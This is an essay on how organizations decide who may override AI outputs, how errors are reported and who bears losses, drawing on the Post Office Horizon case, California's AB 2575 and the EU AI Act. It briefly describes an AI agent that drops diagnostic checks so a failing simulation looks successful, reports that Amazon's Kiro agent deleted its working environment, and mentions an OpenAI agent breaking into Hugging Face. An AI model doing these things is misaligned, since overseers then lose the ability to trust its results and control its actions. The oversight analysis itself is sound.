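# Who may reject AI outputs, who hears of errors, and who pays: how organizations decide

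## The three decisions and the people they affect

An organization that uses AI decides, deliberately or not, who may reject the system's outputs, how reports of its errors reach someone who can act, and who bears the loss when an error gets through. Organizations faced the same three decisions with clerks, contractors and ordinary software long before AI. Lawyers, economists and students of public administration have mostly studied them separately, but in practice the decisions affect one another because they involve the same people. Employees who never learn how past outputs turned out have little basis for rejecting the next one, and those who expect to pay for an error have a reason not to report it.

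An output here means anything an AI system produces that someone may act on, whether a text, a score, a recommendation, or an action the system takes itself. Overriding an output means rejecting or changing that one output.

### The Horizon case

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the supplier Fujitsu, in about September 1999. Horizon contained no AI, but the Post Office got all three decisions wrong with it. Sub-postmasters ran the branches under contract, often inside their own shops. At the end of each trading period they counted cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own records. A sub-postmaster who thought a shortfall was false could not mark it as disputed. A witness told the High Court in a 2019 trial that Horizon was designed without a button for this (judgment published online by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026).

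In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. It found that a number of Post Office employees also knew this, or should have known. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" and made sub-postmasters pay. In *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, the trial judge, Fraser (2019), described the Post Office's position as being that sub-postmasters had to make good any shortfall unless they could prove it was not their responsibility.

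The Inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Inquiry's later volumes will cover the evidence on who knew what. In July, its chair described them as still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

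### The chain of parties

There are five parties between the development of an AI system and the person an output affects. They differ in what they can see and what they can do about it.

| Party | What it usually sees | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: the company that builds or sells the system | The system's workings, and faults that show up across many customers | Repair, change or withdraw the system; warn its customers |
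| Deployer: the organization that uses the system in its own work | Outputs and results in its own cases | Choose the system, decide where it runs and who checks it, stop using it |
| Manager: the person at the deployer who answers for a piece of work | Volumes, delays, and the complaints that travel upward | Set rules and targets, assign reviewers, discipline staff |
| Reviewer: the employee who checks outputs before or after they take effect | Single outputs, with whatever evidence the screen provides | Override an output, report an error |
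| Affected person: the customer, patient, applicant or citizen | The result in one case, and the facts of that case | Complain, appeal, sue |

The people who know the case and the people who know the machine are at opposite ends of this chain. Horizon is an extreme example, and the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry describes the gap in detail. Sub-postmasters knew what had happened at their own counters, but their transaction logs were available for only 42 days, later 60, and had to be printed on till rolls. They could trace only some discrepancies from those logs. The Post Office had much more data, but the only record of which keys someone had pressed in a branch was in audit files that it had to request from Fujitsu, which charged for such requests. The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to diagnose whether a bug had caused a shortfall.

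Fujitsu could read everything, and its support staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that these would look like the sub-postmaster's own work. Fujitsu kept no logs of this privileged access before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs showed only when a user signed on and off.

An error report is a message from staff, customers or monitoring software that an output was wrong or harmful. Escalation is passing that report to someone with more authority. Horizon users could report errors to a telephone helpline, and they used it heavily. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch near Banbury, made 256 calls about transactions and balancing before the audit that led to her suspension. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, she has always maintained that she got no meaningful help. She later served part of an 18-month prison sentence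 before the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. Fujitsu kept no central count of the bugs that came to light through such complaints, so nobody could work out the total afterwards.

One person can hold more than one place in the chain. Sub-postmasters operated the terminals and also suffered the consequences. The owner of a small firm may be both its manager and its only reviewer. The chain can also have more than five places, since many providers build their products on another company's model.

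### Three ways of using AI

Rejecting an output means different things depending on how much the system does before a person steps in, for example in an accounts office that pays suppliers' invoices.

The office can have the software read each invoice and suggest an amount, leaving a clerk to enter the payment. Nothing happens unless the clerk acts, so the clerk can reject a suggestion by ignoring it. A manager who wants to know how often the suggestions are wrong has to ask clerks to record their reasons for rejecting them, because an ignored suggestion looks the same as an unread one.

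Alternatively, the system can wait for approval, so that the software prepares the payment and holds it until a clerk releases it. Rejecting a payment is then a deliberate act that leaves a record, and it keeps the supplier waiting and lengthens the queue. But if the software releases a payment after a day without an answer, the clerk's silence counts as consent, and during a busy week the office has no approval step. The office also has no real approval step if the clerk can press "release" but has no practical way to refuse.

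To open for the next trading period, sub-postmasters had to complete a branch trading statement using figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. They had to make up any shortfall under £150 at once. For larger shortfalls, they could pay or "settle centrally", which meant paying over time or having the sum deducted from their remuneration. The Post Office argued that a completed statement was a settled account between it and the sub-postmaster. The court rejected this and observed that nobody can blame a sub-postmaster for "accepting" an entry when they had no choice.

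Finally, the system can act alone, so a payment goes out before anyone reviews it. Rejecting the output then means undoing it by recalling the payment, correcting the record, and perhaps compensating someone. This works only if the action is reversible and somebody notices the error. Stop authority, the power to suspend a whole system or block its release, matters more here than the power to override a single output, and so do the limits the office set on the system beforehand.

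Systems that act alone are often AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting through other software. DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an example in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* of an agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent can change the settings and run the simulation again. Loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check would make the simulation finish but hide the evidence that something was wrong with the physics. A reviewer who looks only at the finished simulation would see a success. Agents can also take more actions than a person could sensibly approve one at a time. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days.

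These arrangements apply to individual tasks rather than whole products. The same agent may draft letters for a clerk to send, hold large refunds for a person to approve, and pay small ones without approval.

They also affect who bears the consequences of errors. A scientist who loosens a check to make a run look good knows that the choice may damage their career, but software has no career to lose. The consequences therefore fall on the people and institutions around the system, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry". DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that nobody punishes an autopilot and the law simply holds its makers and operators responsible, but adds that liability does little at the moment of action unless the organization has already turned it into controls, such as limits on access and records for later review. Another such control is a rule that the process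 that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. The Horizon arrangement broke a version of that rule, since the company whose software was in question also diagnosed the problems.

### Authority on paper and in practice

An organization chart shows who has the right to decide, but often not who actually decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, a director may sign every appointment but have no time to read the files, and so always appoint the candidate an assistant ranks first. The director then has formal authority over appointments, while the assistant has real authority.

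Aghion and Tirole explain this by differences in information. In a simplified version of their model, a supervisor with formal authority learns enough to judge a proposal with probability *E*, and a subordinate does so with probability *e*. The supervisor chooses for herself if she is informed. Otherwise, she accepts what an informed subordinate proposes, because on average that serves her better than doing nothing or picking blindly. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If the supervisor is informed one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate decides 72% of the time without anyone breaking a rule. Overload and urgency both lower *E*. Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to raising it, which is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding things out.

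Half of this applies when an AI system takes the subordinate's place. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no access to the underlying evidence has a low *E*, so the system's output will usually stand, whatever the reviewer's job description. Rejections do not discourage the software, but the reviewer may stop looking closely if a manager keeps reinstating outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Dividing work also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. In an office, one person might buy the software, another set its threshold, a third set the daily quota and a fourth click "send" on a wrongful rejection letter.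 Thompson argued for judging individual officials by what each of them contributed, rather than automatically blaming whoever is at the top or spreading the blame equally over everyone.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in her 1996 paper "Accountability in a Computerized Society". She listed it with other barriers to accountability: people tend to treat bugs as inevitable, they tend to blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it.

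The Horizon case has all of this. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged in its *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades." That is true, but such statements make it hard to hold any one person to account. The police have been trying, at great expense, to do what Thompson recommended. They are concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 persons of interest, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* for the broadcaster LBC.

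### How an organization settles such a matter

The most visible way to make these decisions is a written policy, such as a rule that a second person must check any payment above £10,000. Delegation is narrower, because a manager gives a particular person the power to decide particular cases and can take it back. A contract can bind outsiders, such as a provider, as well as employees, and it is the usual place to settle who pays. Law limits what the other methods can do and fills some of the gaps they leave. Custom needs no document, since new staff copy their colleagues. Many organizations never get beyond the last way, default, where nobody takes up the question, so the answer comes from a software setting or the loss stays with whoever it hits first.

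Contracts, custom, software design and court rulings can contradict one another. The sub-postmasters' contracts made them liable for losses. By custom, Post Office staff treated a shortfall on Horizon as a loss without first establishing that it was one. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, and this limited what a sub-postmaster could do at the time more firmly than any policy. Then in March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that, under an unwritten term of the contracts, the Post Office could not seek recovery until it had carried out a reasonable and fair investigation of the cause and established that the loss was genuine. English courts judge whether a contract contains such a term as of the date the parties made it, so the Post Office had been under this duty since the start of each contract, including the years when it was demanding the money.

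## How the right to reject an AI output is given and limited

Sub-postmasters had no way to dispute a Horizon shortfall, and a court had to rely on an unwritten term of their contracts to protect them. An organization that wants its staff to override AI outputs can put their right to do so in writing beforehand. "Staff should use their judgment" is too vague, because it leaves open who may override what, how much effort an override takes, and what happens afterwards to the person who made it.

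### What the right consists of

An imaginary hospital uses software that scores each inpatient's risk of suddenly getting worse. The software recommends how often a nurse should check the patient, and it can order a blood test by itself. The clauses below are invented examples for this hospital.

The policy has to define which outputs staff may reject. Legislators rewrote this definition several times in AB 2575, a 2026 California bill on AI in patient care. Opponents of an early version, including the trade group TechNet, objected that it could cover note-taking and scheduling software, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). The final definition covered only AI that helps with the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. This may exclude software that sets nurses' workloads, which the California Nurses Association had complained about, because deciding how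 many nurses a ward gets may not count as helping with diagnosis or treatment.

> *Illustration:* This policy covers every risk score and checking schedule the software shows for a patient, and every test it orders. It does not cover appointment reminders.

Several people may see the same score, such as the nurse at the bedside, the doctor on call, and a nurse who watches forty patients on screens in another building. Professional licensing partly determines who may override it, since a nurse cannot reject a recommendation on a matter that only a doctor may decide. The person an output concerns often has no right to reject it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health group Kaiser Permanente. Pillion has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. A rule that lets reviewers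 override outputs helps a worker in her position only if a reviewer takes up her case.

For example, a hospital might let the nurse or doctor at the bedside override an AI output on any matter their licence allows them to decide. Staff who monitor patients remotely might be allowed to ask the bedside nurse to override it.

Accepting an output often takes one click. If rejecting it takes a written explanation and a phone call to a senior doctor, a tired nurse will accept some outputs that she doubts. But written reasons may show the hospital where the software goes wrong, and a second opinion can catch a nurse's mistake. The hospital can keep most of this benefit by asking for the reason afterwards and requiring a second approval only for overrides that remove a safeguard, such as checking a patient less often than the software recommends. That might do harm, while checking more often rarely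 does.

For example, a hospital might let a nurse add checks or tests without approval but require the agreement of the nurse in charge to cancel one. If nobody answers within ten minutes, she may cancel it alone. She must enter a reason by the end of the shift.

A record of overrides is of little use unless the hospital also records what the software recommended and what then happened to the patient. The hospital needs to record acceptances too, or it will know only about the errors that somebody caught. These records also let a manager rank nurses by how often they disagree with the software, and nurses who expect to be ranked this way will disagree less.

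> *Illustration:* The hospital keeps each output, the nurse's decision, the reason for it and the patient's later condition for two years. Managers may use these records to find faults in the software, but may not assess a nurse by the number of overrides.

Rules that protect staff who override an AI have to distinguish overriding from deciding badly. A hospital should be able to discipline a nurse who cancels a recommended check because she wants to go home, but not one who merely departs from the recommendation. She needs the same protection when she follows a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise she has a reason to choose whichever option her manager is less likely to punish.

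For example, a hospital could bar managers from disciplining a nurse for overriding or following an AI output, and judge her care by the standard that would apply without the software.

Rejecting outputs one at a time does not stop a faulty system. If an update makes a hospital's software underestimate the risk to patients on a particular drug, forty nurses may each correct their own patient's score while the software keeps producing wrong scores for other patients on the drug. Someone therefore needs the authority to suspend the software. Suspension also removes useful alerts, which is a reason to let a junior manager stop the software briefly and a senior manager decide what happens next. The hospital can stop only its own use, since the provider decides whether to halt the model for everyone.

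For example, a hospital might let the nurse in charge suspend the software on her ward for 24 hours. The medical director then decides whether to restart it, and it stays off if the director makes no decision.

### Sign-off for code at Amazon

Under a sign-off rule, by contrast, nothing goes ahead until a particular person agrees. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. The newspaper linked this to a run of outages. Earlier that month Amazon's shopping site and app had gone down for nearly six hours after a faulty software release. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors.

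The newspaper had also reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their costs.

Amazon disputed both accounts. It denied introducing an approval rule for AI-assisted changes. It said that only one of the retail incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the December outage on an engineer's misconfigured access permissions rather than on Kiro, but said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

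Outsiders cannot tell from this which version of the March events is right, but the answer affects what a sign-off rule could achieve. If Amazon's account is correct, a senior engineer checking AI-written code would have had nothing to reject in any of the retail incidents. The engineer who trusted the wiki advice needed a reason to doubt it before acting.

If the newspaper's account is correct, the rule depends on senior engineers having time to review changes. AI tools let junior engineers produce changes faster, so each senior engineer has more to read. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the approver becomes less likely to know enough to judge a proposal, and real authority moves back to the junior engineer and the tool. The rule also depends on junior engineers declaring which changes involved AI, and the extra wait for approval gives them a reason not to.

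### Nurses' contracts

A company can usually drop its own sign-off rule at any time, but if the rule is in a collective labour contract, the company generally needs the union's agreement to change it before the contract expires. Nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, at hospitals in New York City, and at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh have bargained for clauses on AI. The New York clauses resulted from a strike by nearly 15,000 nurses that began in January 2026.

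A union enforces a contract clause on rejecting AI outputs through the grievance procedure. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for overriding an output, the union can file a grievance and, under most American contracts, take it to a neutral arbitrator, who can cancel the penalty. Many contracts already require "just cause" for discipline, so a nurse may have some protection even if her contract does not mention AI. An explicit clause makes it harder for the hospital to argue that she disobeyed an instruction, but it covers only the workers the union represents.

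A contract also does not guarantee that the software will allow an override. In a survey that the union National Nurses United published in 2024, 29% of nurses reported that they could not override their workplace software's output. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, so the figure is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

### California's AB 2575

The California Nurses Association, which belongs to National Nurses United, wanted everyone who gives direct patient care to have the right to override AI outputs, with or without a union contract. It and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026. The legislature passed the bill on 31 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

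California's Assembly Bill 2575 had three main provisions, which legislators changed considerably before the final version. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) contains the April text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) contains the June text, and GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) contains the final text.

| Provision | April 2026 | June 2026 | Final text |
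|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice to staff at least 90 days before a system's first use, covering its purpose, limits and training data, and stating when they may override it | Information on request, and a list of the systems in use; no statement about overriding | None |
| Retaliation | No retaliation based solely on overriding or relying on an output | Same | Same, with more detail on the worker's remaining duties and on enforcement |
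| Liability | No defence that a worker's failure to override ended the defendant's liability | Same | Same, but defendants may show that they took reasonable precautions, and malpractice suits against licensed clinicians are exempt |

The notice provision would have told nurses that they had the right and given them some basis for using it. Hospitals objected to the paperwork. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the University of California estimated that the April version would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for tracking and getting details from the vendors of every clinical decision system. Some online summaries, including the one GovBuddy prints above the final text, still describe the notice duty as part of the bill.

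The ban on retaliation protected a nurse who followed an output as well as one who rejected it. She still had to meet the normal standard of care and follow her employer's written policies. In the final text, those duties did not include following a policy that staff must defer to the software, so a hospital could not use one to get around the ban. Workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate, order temporary relief and issue citations.

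The ban would have been hard to apply because of the word "solely". An employer who dismisses a nurse can usually find a second reason, such as late paperwork, and that might have been enough to escape the ban. Hospitals had the opposite worry, that the ban could apply when they disciplined a nurse for poor care. When an override harms a patient, the override and the alleged failure of care are the same act. The bill left the Labor Commissioner to decide which of them the hospital had punished, without requiring the commissioner to determine whether the care was adequate. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom explained his veto by saying that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

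The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes the bill as forbidding a hospital to act against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the final text, which let hospitals discipline staff for substandard care. But a hospital would have had to persuade the commissioner that this was its real reason, and it might have let some bad decisions pass to avoid the dispute.

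The liability provision concerned superseding causes, later events that break the legal link between someone's earlier fault and the harm. Suppose the software wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, the nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies. The family sues the software company, which argues that the nurse should have overridden the score and that her failure ended its own responsibility. AB 2575 would have barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including the hospital. The company could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, which might have reduced what it owed, but her failure alone could not have cleared it.

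This provision matters because a right to override can hurt the person who holds it. Once a nurse may reject any output, a company or hospital can say she should have caught every error. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which leaves the nurse as the obvious person to blame.

According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), the state Senate refused to pass the bill on 28 August, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 12 senators not voting. A bill needs a majority of all 40 senators. The senators agreed unanimously to reconsider it, and passed an amended version three days later, before the bill reached the governor.

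### What California enacted instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". From 1 January 2027, health facilities and medical practices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. If the law reserves a clinical function for licensed staff, they may not use AI to perform it on its own (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026).

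AB 1979 and AB 2575 share a principle but differ in who can enforce it. Medical and other licensing boards enforce AB 1979, mostly against facilities and professionals that break it. AB 2575 would have given nurses themselves somewhere to complain. A hospital could comply with AB 1979 on paper by adopting a policy that clinicians decide, even if a ward manager questions every override at the next staff appraisal.

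Two other new laws address some of the same issues. SB 503 requires developers of clinical AI to give the organizations that use it documentation on its intended uses, foreseeable risks and training data. AB 2575 once required a similar notice, but under SB 503 the information goes to the hospital, and the nurse sees it only if the hospital passes it on. SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing employees based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the output with other evidence, such as supervisor reviews or work product. This is closer to what a worker like Pillion needs, because a reviewer must look beyond her score before anyone acts on it.

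Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had asked for, Johnson reports. Newsom vetoed the other two, both of which would have protected health workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the package but said more work was needed on AI in healthcare and on human oversight.

### The federal bill

The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced in the US Senate in autumn 2025, would let health professionals across the country override the outputs of AI systems that support clinical decisions, and would protect them from retaliation for doing so. Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and a senator would have to introduce it again.

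### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the right to reject an AI output through both system design and workplace rules. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit, education and public benefits.

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider builds the system. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, and decide in a particular case to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A provider that sold hiring software with no way to change a candidate's ranking would have trouble meeting these requirements.

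When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Any one of them can stop a wrong match by declining to confirm it, which would be harder if two people had to agree to override the system.

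Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace.

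A reviewer whose manager reinstates every output she rejects arguably lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires. But unlike AB 2575, neither article bans retaliation, so a reviewer whose employer punishes her for overriding an output would have to rely mainly on her country's employment law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, a deployer in Europe may owe similar duties under data protection or employment law.

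### Why employers limit overrides and workers want them

One good reason for employers to limit overrides is accuracy. If the software is right more often than the staff, an override is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one, though this depends on the task and on which outputs people reject. In the letter *Vote NO on AB 2575*, the California Hospital Association (2026) and its allies warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override outputs without review or supervision, letting them decide subjectively whether to use potentially life-saving information.

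Consistency is another reason to limit the right to reject AI outputs. A hospital that uses the same protocol on every ward can find out whether it works, but only if staff mostly follow it. Managers can also plan beds and shifts more easily when similar cases lead to similar decisions.

Equal treatment matters most where an organization hands out money or opportunities. Two applicants with the same income and debts should get the same answer on a loan, whichever loan officer handles the application. Officers who can make exceptions freely may make more of them for people who resemble themselves. Unexplained exceptions are also hard to defend in court.

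The last of these arguments has a weakness, because software can be consistent and still treat people unequally. The California Assembly's analysis describes a tool from 2007 that estimated whether a woman with a previous caesarean could safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white patients, and doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. A doctor who overrode the tool for one of these patients would have departed from the standard procedure but treated her more equally.

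Workers' strongest reason for wanting the right is that they may have information the software lacks. The same analysis describes a hospital's model for sorting pneumonia patients by risk, which recommended sending those with asthma home. Asthmatics in the data were less likely to die of pneumonia, but this was because hospitals gave them extra care from the start. A nurse who knows how the ward treats asthmatics would see the mistake at once. The developers found this mistake in testing, but a right to override is meant for those that testing misses.

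The other reason is that nurses and doctors risk their licences over the result. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United quotes Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, calling nurses "the last line of defense for our patients". Ortega's office argued that employers were forcing healthcare workers to use AI tools, and that these workers should not be liable for AI errors when they exercise professional judgment. In April, committee members at the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences thought an early version of the bill might go too far by shielding workers from professional accountability and placing it all on the employer. Legislators then added that workers must still meet the standard of care.

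Health workers were divided over the bill. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed it, as did the state's societies of radiologists and pathologists. Doctors' reasons may differ from nurses' because many doctors run practices, which the bill would have treated as deployers with duties of their own.

The hospitals and the nurses disagreed more about what may follow an override than about the override itself. In their letter, the hospitals said that clinicians already keep "full oversight and responsibility". They objected most sharply that the bill would expose them to liability for correcting a clinician's error through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a decision afterward. A hospital can let an override take effect immediately and still have colleagues review it later. It would also need to review a sample of accepted outputs, because reviewing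 only overrides would miss cases where the software misjudged a patient and the nurse did not question it.

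## Whether people use that right, and when using it helps

The right to override an AI output does little if reviewers never use it, and does harm if they mostly override correct outputs. Researchers have found both problems in welfare offices, courts, hospitals and shops. They mostly studied scoring software that is older and simpler than the AI organizations buy now.

### What a reviewer needs

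A reviewer needs time to look at the case, information beyond the output, the skill to judge it, and some assurance that rejecting an output will not count against her. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue more generally that people can intervene only if they understand when something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

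Poland's employment offices had most of these problems at once. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research organization in Berlin, reported in 2019 that counsellors lacked time to look into the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed the software was objective.

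A manager can leave reviewers too little time to check outputs without changing the policy, by giving each of them more cases. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx had picked out the claims by comparing tests with diagnoses. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Doctors working at that speed have real authority over almost none of the rejections they formally decide.

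Employers also tend not to budget for checking AI outputs. The newsletter Confluence (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by Glean, a workplace AI vendor. The workers estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools context, comparing and checking answers, and fixing wrong ones. Of those who used AI, 69% admitted to passing on work that they could not explain or, in the worst cases, believed to be wrong.

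A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can notice a typing error in the data but not a fact the data left out. She also may not learn from experience, because she never hears about some mistakes. A recruiter who follows hiring software's advice, for example, will find out which hires were bad but not which rejected candidates would have done well. People tend to rely more on AI advice when a task is hard and unpredictable, even if the AI is less accurate on such tasks and so most needs checking.

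Reviewers can lose skill while working with the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths is also worse at noticing when the software misses one.

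Attention can fade too, especially when the software is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI.

### The call-time dispute at Kaiser

Outsiders have trouble finding out whether an employer penalizes staff for using their judgment, because the employer holds the records. In CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser Permanente telephone advice nurses said that managers routinely criticize nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call or summon them to performance meetings. They also said that call length feeds into a monthly score.

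Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, said she stayed on the line with a suicidal patient for more than an hour until the police arrived, knowing that the call would raise her average call time for weeks. She had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that the colleagues had done everything right except keep the call short. She had not seen anyone dismissed for a long call. A call-centre nurse who spoke to KFF Health News said the limit for a call was 12 minutes and called it "an unwritten rule".

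Kaiser denies this, saying that it does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce limits on call length, and that people review what its call-centre tools produce. It also told reporters that, for security and operational reasons, it does not share details of its internal systems, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026). Without the scoring rules or a sample of the monthly scores, nobody outside Kaiser can determine whether call time counts toward the scores. The Markup also says that the effect on patients is unclear.

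The nurses complained about how Kaiser manages their calls, not about being forbidden to override an AI recommendation. But the pressure they describe would also discourage overrides, because a nurse who doubts a recommendation has to ask the patient more questions, which lengthens the call.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

In the UnitedHealth case, former patients and their families allege that staff could depart from a program's predictions but risked their jobs if they did. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the American public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program, nH Predict, to predict how many days of nursing home care a patient will need after leaving hospital, based on a comparison with about six million earlier patients.

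The medical news site STAT investigated the program in 2023. According to its account in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees who did not follow the predictions closely faced dismissal. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A shorter stay for one patient can offset a longer stay for another, but a care coordinator who believes that most of her patients need more time cannot give it to them and still meet the target.

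UnitedHealth disputes that the program decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, called it a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and said coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

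The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealth had paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Other patients and their families joined the suit. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will have to ask whether the doctors who signed the denials actually made them.

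Staff incentives matter to that question, and UnitedHealth resisted handing over documents about them. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such stays (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court refused to extend this to every naviHealth employee, but it also ordered UnitedHealth to produce its internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict. The order cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the program in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegation, although stricter rules for human reviewers could also have raised the rate.

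No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied almost all of it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

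### How often people override

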